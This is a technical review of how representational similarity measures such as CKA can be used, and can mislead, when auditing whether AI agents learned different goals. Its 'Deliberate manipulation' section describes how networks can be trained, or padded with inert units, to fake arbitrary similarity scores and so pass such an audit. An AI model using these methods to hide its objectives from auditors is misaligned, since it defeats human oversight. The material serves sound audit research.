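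Confounds like this probably also exist in the image sets that neuroscientists use. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic et al. (2024) found that confounds in the images produced high RSA scores for pairs of systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. They recommend manipulating images to remove the confounds. For agents, this means varying each candidate goal independently and holding fixed whatever both agents obviously represent. A researcher can repeat the calculation within many layouts and average the results, so that the answer doesn't depend on one layout.

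### When the candidate goals are unknown

An auditor often doesn't have two candidate goals in mind, such as reaching a coin or reaching a wall. One option is to look for states where the agents would act differently. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) run one agent and, in every state it reaches, record the action the other would have chosen. They collect the states where the two actions differ, then swap the agents' roles. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also runs both agents onward from each such state for a set number of steps. If they end up in the same place, they probably just took different routes, but a difference in goals is more likely if they don't.

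This search covers only states that one of the agents reaches, so it may find nothing on the training levels. When it finds something, the agents already behave differently there, and watching them may be more informative than comparing their activations.

The alternative is to search for inputs that the two networks represent differently, whatever they do. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) introduced a version of this for image classifiers. It starts from a noise image and gradually adjusts it until two networks disagree about what it shows, which requires no correct label. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended the idea from classifications to representations. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks or datasets, including identifying faces, reconstructing images of faces and classifying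 objects. An optimiser then adjusted a set ξ of synthetic faces to maximise

$$U(\xi) = \sum_m p(m)\, f\!\left(\psi(\tilde y^m, \hat y^m \mid \xi) - \max_{m' \neq m} \psi(\tilde y^m, \hat y^{m'} \mid \xi)\right).$$

Here ỹᵐ lists the distances between faces in network m, and ŷᵐ lists the distances in a second copy of m trained from different starting weights. The function ψ measures how well one list predicts the other, p(m) is the prior probability of each network, and f is an increasing function that penalises the set heavily when some other network predicts m better than m's second copy does. The second copy makes the method suitable for auditing, because an optimiser that only increased the difference between two networks could probably do so even if they had identical goals and differed only in their starting weights.

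*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) found that the representations of six networks overlapped on randomly sampled faces, but that on optimised faces every layer was clearly distinct from all layers of the other networks. With random frontal faces, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than any other, while optimised faces revealed several differences. The networks were known to have different training tasks, and some also had different training data, so the experiment does not establish that the method would find an unintended learned objective.

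Golan and colleagues' optimiser needs gradients through both the networks and the program that draws the faces, and few game engines provide them. A researcher can instead generate many levels and select from them. Selecting only for the greatest disagreement tends to produce near-duplicates. *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* reports this problem from the 2026 Re-Align Challenge, a contest to find 1,000 images on which a fixed suite of vision models had the lowest average CKA. Picking the top 1,000 images by estimated disagreement gave an average CKA of 0.52. Penalising images that resembled ones already chosen reduced it to 0.49, and using a learned measure of resemblance, with other adjustments, reduced it to 0.46.

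A researcher who can do none of this should at least use varied inputs. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends combining natural inputs with controlled ones that reduce confounding, and holding out some categories to test whether the result generalises. Ordinary test inputs are sometimes enough to distinguish networks known to differ, but an auditor cannot rely on this.

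### Whether a score carries over to other inputs

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tests how well the similarity between models on one dataset predicts their similarity on another. It computes linear CKA for every pair among 64 vision models, separately on each of 23 image datasets, then correlates the scores for each pair of datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). Model pairs therefore keep largely the same order from most to least similar, but the scores on one dataset leave over 40% of the variation in the scores on another unexplained. Datasets of aircraft and medical images agreed particularly poorly with the others.

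The "objective" in the paper's title is the training objective. Ciernik and colleagues compared models trained to classify labelled images, to match images with text, or to learn from images without labels. Similarities among the models trained without labels carried over best from one image dataset to another, and those between classifiers and image–text models carried over worst. These results don't show what goal any model pursues. The training objective was also partly confounded with the training data, since only image–text models had learned from the largest datasets.

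The link between representational similarity and accuracy also varied by dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, many pairs of accurate models had representations with low similarity.

A conclusion can depend more on the dataset than on the measure. Earlier work used CKA to argue that image classifiers trained to be robust have similar representations. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that other measures agreed with CKA when the dataset stayed the same. But with a different dataset and ordinary images as input, the relation between robustness and similarity was no longer significant.

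*Dogs aren't Cars*, a paper from the winners of the Re-Align Challenge, attributes much of this dependence to CKA mixing agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. If the images include dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier will place the dogs close together and far from the cars. The resulting blocks of high similarity dominate the similarity tables, much as the layout did for agents A and B. The team's write-up, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, splits each model's activations into the average for each category and the deviations from it. When all the images belong to one category, that average is the same for every image, so centring removes it.

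The team searched 6,250 photographs of dogs and wild canids for the 1,000 that minimised the average CKA among 25 stand-in models. On the contest's suite of about 141 models, the chosen images gave an average CKA of 0.45, the lowest of any entry.

The argument is sound, but the contest result is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. The score reflects both the restriction to dogs and the search for divergent images, and the entry that reached 0.46 had drawn its images from many categories. The dog photographs also came from 125 ImageNet classes, which classifiers trained on ImageNet learn to tell apart, so restricting the images to dogs removes the difference between dogs and cars but not the differences between breeds such as beagles and poodles.

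The same team won the contest's other track, which asked for the 20 models with the most similar representations. In *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, they report that they expected vision transformers to be the most similar, but the best set consisted mainly of small convolutional networks, with an average CKA of 0.76. They suggest that small networks have too little capacity to differ, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their results also suggest that the choice of inputs can change which models appear most similar. In one of their two trial runs, a group of larger networks scored higher than the small ones (0.70 against 0.68), but on the organisers' hidden images the small ones scored higher (0.76 against 0.74).

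#### Symmetries in the inputs

Coinciding goals and shared categories raise the similarity score, but a symmetry in the inputs can lower it even when nothing relevant differs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four units that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90° apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. If no direction on the circle is special, rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ doesn't change what later layers can compute, provided those layers adjust to match.

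The similarity table depends on φ. With the four compass points as inputs and φ at 0°, each input activates a single unit, and any two different inputs have a similarity of 0. When φ is 45°, each input activates two units equally, and neighbouring inputs have a similarity of 0.5. Linear CKA between the two networks is only 0.82, even though they are equivalent.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth tested this in trained networks. They trained 1,000 autoencoders, which learn to compress and then reconstruct their inputs, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. By chance, the networks ended up with different values of φ. Pairs that differed more in φ had lower CKA (a correlation of −0.91), but reconstruction error was essentially unrelated to φ (0.03). An auditor who took low CKA as a sign of different objectives would have wrongly flagged many of these pairs.

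The effect becomes small when many broadly tuned units cover the circle, and it matters only if the task has the symmetry. A platform game lacks it because gravity distinguishes up from down, but an open arena may have no special compass direction. If the symmetry is known, the researcher can pair A's activations for each state with B's activations for a rotated version of that state, try every rotation and keep the best match. If the symmetry is unknown, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth see no clear way to correct for it.

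### A common set of states

Row i must be the same input in both matrices. If each agent plays its own game, the inputs stop matching soon after the agents first act differently. The resulting score can still look meaningful. Keshari (2026) found this in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, using agents trained on ProcGen, the family of games that includes CoinRun. Keshari compared one agent's activations on observations from training levels with its activations on different observations from new levels. In the game FruitBot, CKA was 0.26 when the rows were matched by time step. Two sets of training levels matched in the same way gave almost the same value, 0.25, and shuffling the rows of one set reduced both scores to 0.04. The score reflected how far into the episode each observation came and depended little on whether the level was new.

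The usual solution is to record trajectories once and feed the same observations to both agents, ignoring the actions they would have taken. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) did this in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* with Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm, after training it on ten tasks in succession. The final model still performed the earlier tasks well in familiar scenes, but its success often fell to nearly zero when the lighting, camera angle or other details changed. CKA between earlier and later versions of the model also showed more change on the altered scenes than on the familiar ones, so comparing the versions only on familiar scenes would have missed much of the change.

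The comparison also depends on which model's trajectories the researcher records. Ruiz and colleagues used the final model's trajectories for familiar scenes. The final model failed too often in altered scenes, so there they used trajectories from the version that had just learned each task. This difference may account for part of the extra change. They argue that it can't account for all of it, because the vision layers processed the same frames and their CKA differed by at most 0.02 between familiar and altered scenes.

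With two agents, it is sensible to record trajectories from both and report the scores for each set separately, since one agent's trajectories may include states the other would never reach. Agents with memory need the whole sequence of observations, because their activations depend on earlier observations. Any random input must also be the same for every agent. Pi0 produces actions by gradually refining random noise, so Ruiz and colleagues gave every version of it the same noise and compared the versions at the first refinement step, before their predictions could change the input.

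### Which layer and which token

*From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes the final hidden layer as a common choice for comparison. ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures, mainly uses this layer because it feeds directly into the classifier and so stays close to the model's behaviour. This is also a drawback when agents behave alike, because the closer a layer is to the output, the more its activations may reflect the chosen action, on which the agents agree. Earlier layers may represent the coin and the wall separately, but they also carry information that later layers never use. In the maze network that seeks cheese, the channels that track the cheese were about halfway through the network.

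Comparing all layers is safer than choosing one, but networks of different depths also require a rule for pairing their layers. This rule can greatly change the similarity score. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 language models on passages from Wikipedia. The lowest score for any pair was 0.106 with a global average over layers and 0.288 with an average over the best-matched layers. Searching for the best match raises the score even for unrelated networks, and reporting only the least similar layer lowers it even for equivalent ones. The researcher should choose the rule before seeing the results, or report every layer.

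Each layer of a language model produces a separate activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), but the comparison needs one row per input. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so only the final token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) uses the final token to represent each state for a transformer that learns to navigate mazes. Ruiz and colleagues average over tokens instead. Averaging is less sensitive to the wording at the end of the prompt, but it dilutes local differences, so a difference at only one token out of 100 becomes a hundred times smaller. Models from different developers may also split the same text into different tokens, so their twelfth tokens may not correspond, but their final tokens and averages remain comparable. If the comparison includes answers as well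 as prompts, both models need to process the same written answer, just as game agents need the same recorded states.

### How many inputs

In a finite sample, even unrelated representations have a CKA above zero. Keshari gives the average score that results from randomly shuffling the rows of one matrix:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{PR_X\,PR_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

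Here n is the number of inputs and the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions over which the activity spreads. For agents A and B, PR is 35²/707 = 1.73, so the chance level with eight states is 0.25. With the four states that share a layout, the chance level is 0.41, which is higher than the actual score of 0.22. Four states would be far too few for real, noisy agents. A thousand states with the same balance of coin and wall positions would still give a score of 0.22, but the chance level would be about 0.001.

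Raw scores can also mislead when networks use different numbers of directions, because the chance level depends on that number. In Keshari's mismatched FruitBot comparison, one architecture's score was 3.44 times another's, but dividing each score by its chance level reduced the ratio to 1.14.

A debiased version of CKA corrects for this. It leaves out each input's similarity to itself, which is large in both tables whether or not the networks agree, and adjusts the averages to match. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared image models with brain scans and found that ordinary CKA could give similar scores for real and shuffled data when the debiased score was close to zero. The ordinary score also rose with the number of features relative to the number of inputs, so the correction is especially important for wide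 layers and small samples.

For large and varied image collections, Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 diverse images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately. *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection* used 2,048 images and lists this as a limitation. The comparison of 23 language models used between 817 and 1,319 prompts from each of four sources. A researcher can check whether a sample is large enough by computing the score on random halves of it and seeing whether the scores agree.

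For agents, those halves should consist of whole episodes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from ten episodes contain far less variety than 10,000 frames from separate levels. Ruiz and colleagues recorded activations once every five actions and computed CKA within each scene before averaging. Their simplest set of tasks allowed 220 actions per attempt, which gives at most about 44 rows per scene.

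## Where CKA gives misleading answers

CKA can give a misleading score even when a researcher uses plenty of well-chosen inputs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) explains one way this happens. It compares a network's activations with a copy in which the activations for some inputs have moved, and proves how far the score can fall even if the move doesn't affect the output of later layers.

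### What happens when some points move

Treat each row of a centred activation matrix X as a point. One group of points, S, stays where it is, and all the others move the same distance c in the same direction. If ρ is the share of points in S, then as c grows the linear CKA between X and the altered copy approaches

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\!\left[\lVert x\rVert^2\right]}\cdot\sqrt{PR_X}.$$

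The first factor depends only on the sizes of the groups. The second is the squared length of S's average point divided by the average squared length of all the points, so it is small when S's average point is close to the overall average. PR is again the participation ratio, or effective dimension.

The formula does not depend on the direction of the move, and the limit is the same whichever group moves. Once the gap between the groups is very large, the copy's similarity table contains little except which group each point belongs to. CKA then measures how closely the original table matches that split.

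Agent A from the earlier example has strengths of 3 for the coin, 1 for the wall and 5 for the layout. If a copy of agent A is altered so that the four states with the coin on one side move far away from the other four, the CKA between agent A and the copy approaches 0.34. The limit is 0.94 if the states split by layout instead, and 0.04 if they split by wall position. Each change amounts to making one unit's signal much stronger, which the next layer could cancel by reducing a weight.

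A single outlier is the extreme case. Take 10,000 points with an effective dimension of 25, and move one point whose length was originally typical, so that the second factor is 1. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times\sqrt{25}\approx 0.0005.$$

Keshari's formula for the chance level gives the same value here, because the copy's participation ratio falls to 1. CKA is therefore the same as it would be with shuffled rows, even though 9,999 of the 10,000 points match perfectly.

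The outlier does have to be very far away. If it moves in a direction in which the other points don't vary, CKA is still 0.98 at 20 times the typical length, then falls to 0.70 at 45 times and 0.20 at 100 times. Davari and colleagues also needed a fairly large distance when they moved one of 10,000 points in a real image classifier. The effect is easier to produce with more outliers. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) moved 2% of the points in random directions, and CKA eventually fell almost to zero on both artificial data and the activations of a vision transformer.

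### False alarms

Moving a whole class of inputs can leave every classification unchanged. A linear classifier has a weight vector w for each class and computes that class's score for a point x as w·x. Suppose all the points in one class move by cv, where v is perpendicular to every weight vector. Then

$$w\cdot(x+cv) = w\cdot x + c\,(w\cdot v) = w\cdot x,$$

so every score stays the same however large c becomes. Such a direction always exists if the layer has more units than there are classes.

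Davari and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the last layer before the output, they found the planes that best separated the classes. These planes sorted about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of the planes. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to nearly zero, while a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy.

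Duplicate units can also cause false alarms. For example, two networks might each use a coin signal and a wall signal of equal strength. The first stores the coin signal in ten identical units, and the second stores the wall signal in ten. Each divides the duplicated units' outgoing weights by ten, so both networks compute the same function. The CKA between them is 0.20, and with a hundred copies it is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function.

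*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) fitted linear maps that translate one trained network's activations into a form another trained network's later layers can use. Some of these maps preserved high performance even though CKA dropped significantly.

In an audit, this kind of false alarm would appear as a low CKA score between agents that behave alike on a wide range of inputs, including inputs on which the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. If a few outliers cause the low score, removing the rows with the largest activations should raise it. If the activations for a whole group of inputs have shifted, CKA should be high within each group and low only on the full set. Duplicate units leave CCA at 1 because they add no new information, so a high CCA with a low CKA suggests that the agents differ in how prominently they represent the same information.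 None of these checks rules out a difference in goals, since an agent's goal may affect how prominently it represents something.

### Missed differences

Davari and colleagues also compared three networks with the same architecture. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and another on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left the third untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the others was high across five seeds. But the filters in those layers looked very different, and probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) showed that the features were not equally useful for recognising the images.

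This result does not follow from the theorem. A likely explanation is that even a random early layer preserves much of the images' structure, so all three similarity tables resemble one computed from the raw pixels. For the same reason, two game agents that see the same screens could have high CKA in their early layers, whatever objectives they learned.

Language models provide a more extreme example. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. CKA between their middle layers reached 0.99, yet the models scored 82.9% and 24.5% on a test of mathematics problems. A few units with very large activations accounted for much of the similarity. In the five models the paper surveyed, the largest unit's average activation was 32 to 83 times the median unit's. Removing the top 1% of units from each model changed which layers appeared to correspond and left a similarity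 of only 0.38 between the last layers. These two models differed in competence rather than goals, but CKA could miss a difference in goals for the same reason.

This problem is more serious in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest activations were only 30–40, and explaining the same share of the variance took hundreds of components.

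The choice of tokens also affects CKA. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds these extreme values mainly on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They persist through the middle layers and shrink near the last layer. If two models have huge activations on the same few inputs, those inputs dominate both tables and CKA approaches 1. If only one model has them, CKA falls towards zero. Researchers who use the final token of each prompt should therefore avoid mixing prompts that end in full stops with prompts that end in ordinary words.

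Large gaps between groups of points can hide differences between representations from CKA, even without outliers. Soares and colleagues constructed two distant clusters of points and shuffled some of the points within one of them. This destroys the cluster's internal arrangement, but CKA still approaches 1 as the gap between the clusters grows. Categories of inputs can form such clusters. CKA can also miss the loss of small principal components that later layers need.

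CKA near 1 for almost every pair of layers is a warning sign. In the two Qwen models, CKA averaged 0.98 across the whole middle block, so it could hardly distinguish one pair of layers from another. In such cases, the researcher can remove the largest units or principal components and check whether the remaining activations are still similar.

### Few inputs, many units

The chance level of CKA can be very high when a layer has more units than there are inputs. For two matrices of independent random numbers, each with N rows and P columns, an approximation given in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* simplifies to

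$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units (the width of Qwen3-8B), the expected score for pure noise is 0.80. Trained networks usually have a much lower chance level because their activity spreads over far fewer directions than they have units. If both networks had an effective dimension of 25, the chance level would be 0.025.

This bias can raise the CKA score as the data get worse. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) added random noise to language-model activations in one test and shuffled the correspondence between inputs in another. Ordinary CKA rose in both tests, but debiased CKA did not. Recording only a sample of each network's units adds another source of error, which *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) analyses.

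*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers a correction that works for any measure. The researcher shuffles the rows of one matrix many times, computes the score each time, and takes a high percentile of the scores, usually the 95th, as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the raw score s is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. A researcher who reports the best match among many layers must repeat the same search on every shuffled version.

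Calibration can change a study's conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. However, calibration removes only the similarity expected between unrelated representations, so it doesn't remove the similarity two agents share because they were trained on the same game.

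### Why similar scores do not add up

Treating 1 − CKA as a distance can also cause errors, because 1 − CKA violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one agent represents only the coin, a second represents only the wall, and a third represents both with equal strength. The third has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others, so its distance from each is 0.29. The first two have a CKA of 0 with each other, so the distance between them is 1, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. A clustering program that relies on the triangle inequality could group the first two agents together because both resemble the third.

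*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) fixes this by taking the arccosine of CKA, which turns the score into an angle. The angles in the example are 45°, 45° and 90°, which satisfy the inequality. Applied to angles, the inequality also shows that even if two agents each have a CKA of 0.9 with a reference, the CKA between them could be as low as 0.62.

### Other measures and repairs

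Davari and colleagues recommend using CKA alongside other measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures. They also note that many applications may never involve some of the changes they studied. Extreme outliers may well be rare in small agents that one team trains with the same recipe, and they are easy to check for. But they can arise without anyone intending them, as they did in the language models with massive activations.

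Procrustes distance is a useful second measure. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) compares CKA with normalised Bures similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that carries the same information as Procrustes distance on normalised data. The two scores can differ by a factor of two or three for the same networks. One reason is that CKA gives more weight to large components. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirmed this by altering one principal component of a neural recording at a time.

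The Bures score is therefore less sensitive to outliers. When the single outlier has moved 100 times the typical length, the Bures score is 0.71, compared with 0.20 for CKA, but it still falls to 0.01 as the distance grows further.

Replacing the linear kernel with an RBF kernel helps only if the bandwidth is narrow. When Davari and colleagues moved one of two neighbouring clouds of points, CKA dropped below 0.2 for both the linear kernel and an RBF kernel of the usual width. A bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance removed the effect, but they consider the resulting scores much less informative because those scores reflect only very local relationships.

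*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) introduces manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which adapts the kernel to the local shape of the data. For each point, MKA keeps only the k nearest neighbours, gives closer ones more weight, and scales the weights so that every point has the same total. A distant outlier's row in the kernel matrix therefore carries no more weight than any other point's row. When Islam and colleagues moved two clouds of points apart, MKA settled at a fairly high value while ordinary CKA kept falling.

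Comparing nearest neighbours can also reveal differences that a shared factor hides. The nearest neighbour of any state is the one that differs only in wall position for agent A, and the one that differs only in coin position for agent B. The agents therefore share no neighbours at k = 1, despite a CKA of 0.91, but share all of them at k = 2, so a simple count of shared neighbours depends heavily on k. It also ignores the large-scale arrangement. Soares and colleagues moved an entire cluster far away without changing the score.

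Their own measure, the triplet similarity index, is the fraction of triplets for which two representations agree on whether point x is closer to y than to z. Unrelated representations score about 0.5, and moving 2% of 1,000 points lowers a perfect score to about 0.94 at worst. One minus the index also satisfies the triangle inequality. But a large shared factor can still inflate the index, so the choice of inputs matters. Agents A and B score 0.90 on all eight states and 0.67 on the four that share a layout.

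No fix for CKA is best on every task. In a benchmark that Islam and colleagues ran, MKA had the best average rank on vision tasks, but ordinary CKA clearly did best on language tasks.

### Deliberate manipulation

A developer can also change CKA scores on purpose. Davari and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and computed the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then retrained the network with two penalties, one for changing its outputs and one for any difference between its table of CKA scores and a target table. The training program raised the weight of the second penalty while accuracy held up and lowered it when accuracy dropped too far.

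The resulting networks could have almost any pattern of scores. Making all layers look similar left accuracy at 85.5%, and making them all look dissimilar left it at 85.4%. Other networks produced tables that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. On corrupted images unlike the training data, the networks with uniformly high or low similarity averaged 66.0% and 65.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the original, so this test would not have exposed the manipulation either. The experiments already used an unbiased estimator, so debiasing would not have helped. Accuracy sometimes fell further, as when making all the layers of a vision transformer dissimilar reduced it from 88.7% to 85.2%.

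A plot of one manipulated network's last hidden layer showed that training had reached the target by moving a group of points from a single class far from the rest. Nobody had specified this method, which resembles the one in the theorem.

These experiments manipulated the similarity between layers of one network, but an auditor would usually compare a suspect with a separate reference. The invented agents show that this comparison is vulnerable too. If agent B gains three units that reproduce agent A's activations at three times their strength, and all the outgoing weights of those units are zero, B behaves exactly as before but its CKA with A rises from 0.91 to 0.999. On the four states that share a layout, CKA rises from 0.22 to 0.99. The squared Procrustes distance on all eight states falls from 0.23 to 0.004, so adding that measure would not help.

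High similarity can also be a side effect of ordinary training, because some developers train a small model to match the internal activations of a larger one. When Yang and colleagues did this with the two Qwen models, the small model's score on mathematics problems rose to 46% and then fell to 11%. During the fall, the cosine similarity between matched layers, which the training optimised, continued to rise from 0.97 to 0.98. Similarity between two models is therefore poor evidence that they behave alike once training has optimised it.

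Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloadable models. A high CKA score between such a model and a public reference deserves little weight, because the developer may have trained the model towards that reference, deliberately or not. A private reference is harder to imitate, but a developer who knows the auditor's training recipe could train a similar model and copy its activations.

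## Setting a baseline and testing the measure on known cases

A CKA score of 0.9 between two agents may be unusually high or unusually low. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks on the same task and varied how much training data they shared. For pairs that shared all of it, CKA on the trend lines was about 0.57 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 0.87 for small language models and 0.99 for autoencoders. A score of 0.9 would be very high for two of those classifiers, but low enough for two of the autoencoders to suggest a problem with one of them. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* also found no consistent threshold for a good score, because what counts as good depends on the measure and the dataset.

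### What to compare a score with

Gröger and colleagues shuffle rows to find the score that unrelated representations would get, and they also compute a p-value from the shuffles. If b of K shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, then p = (1 + b)/(K + 1), so 200 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 1/201. The calculation assumes that the rows are interchangeable when the representations are unrelated, which is false for successive frames of a game. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, instead slides one sequence along the other and wraps the end round to the beginning, which keeps neighbouring moments together. But two agents trained on the same game will almost always get a low p-value from this kind of test, whatever their goals, because they process the same screens.

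Untrained networks are a more demanding comparison, because they too can have a high CKA on the same inputs. In an example from *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), ordinary CKA was at least as high for two random image networks as for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. After the researchers adjusted for the similarity of the images, the random pair's score was 0.43, much lower than the trained pair's.

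To find out how much agents with the same goal differ, researchers train the same architecture several times with the same data and reward, changing only the random seed. If agents trained with different rewards are as similar to each other as these agents are, the measure has found no effect of the reward.

A baseline needs more than one pair of seeds. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) compares representations learned from different subjects' neural recordings, and it found that the seed accounted for 57–69% of the variance in the representational measures. Its estimate of the highest agreement that could be expected ranged from 0.25 to 0.46 across seeds, so a baseline from a single run could have been badly wrong.

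The seeds also have to vary every source of randomness that differs between the agents being compared. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) examined copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds for pretraining, fine-tuning or both. On one set of difficult sentences, pairs that shared a pretraining run gave the same answer 88.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% for pairs that did not. A baseline built from several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model therefore underestimates how much independently trained models differ.

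Runs with different seeds may have learned different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents had the same reward, but some preferred the green line and others the yellow gem. If a researcher treats such runs as a same-goal baseline, the baseline will include the difference the comparison is meant to find. Checking each run's behaviour on inputs that separate the candidate goals before adding it to the baseline can help avoid this.

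### Sensitivity and specificity

Random seeds also let researchers test the measures themselves. Ding and colleagues argue that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They began with two simple tests on BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 units.

To test specificity, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of another that differed only in its pretraining seed, and averaged the results over five pairs of models. Under PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any layer in its own model, so changing the seed affected the score more than moving through the whole depth of the network. CKA did better: layer 7 was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers once they were four or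 five apart.

To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of a layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. They counted a change as detectable once the distance exceeded the average distance between two seeds. They also trained a probe on the remaining activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the last layer, CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were gone, leaving about 23 of 768, and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance detected it with about 85% of the components deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%.

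CKA's poor result follows from how it weights components. If a representation's components have variances λᵢ and a researcher keeps only some of them, the formulas for CKA and squared Procrustes distance reduce to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\rm kept}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\rm all}\lambda_i^2}}, \qquad d^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\rm kept}\lambda_i}{\sum_{\rm all}\lambda_i}}.$$

Agent A's coin, wall and layout have variances of 9, 1 and 25. If it loses both the coin and the wall, its new representation still has a CKA of 0.94 with the original, and the squared Procrustes distance between them is 0.31. Suppose that two seeds typically differ as much as agents A and B do, with a CKA of 0.91 and a squared distance of 0.23. The loss would then exceed the typical difference between seeds when measured by Procrustes distance, but not when measured by CKA.

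Both simple tests assume that changing the seed makes no important difference. Ding and colleagues drop that assumption in their main procedure, which measures what each network can do:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in a known way, such as seed, layer or number of deleted components.
2. Choose a reference representation A, normally the one with the highest accuracy f on some task.
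3. For every representation B in the set, compute the difference in accuracy |f(A) − f(B)| and the distance d(A, B).
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

The most accurate representation is the reference because two poor models can be far apart simply because they make different mistakes. A rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 1 would mean that ranking the representations by distance from the reference gives exactly the same order as ranking them by loss of accuracy. Even a good measure should fall well short of 1, because networks also differ in ways that one task doesn't capture.

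| What varied, and the accuracy tested | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer; probe for film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components; same probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; unfamiliar sentences (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

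### A hundred models with the same test score

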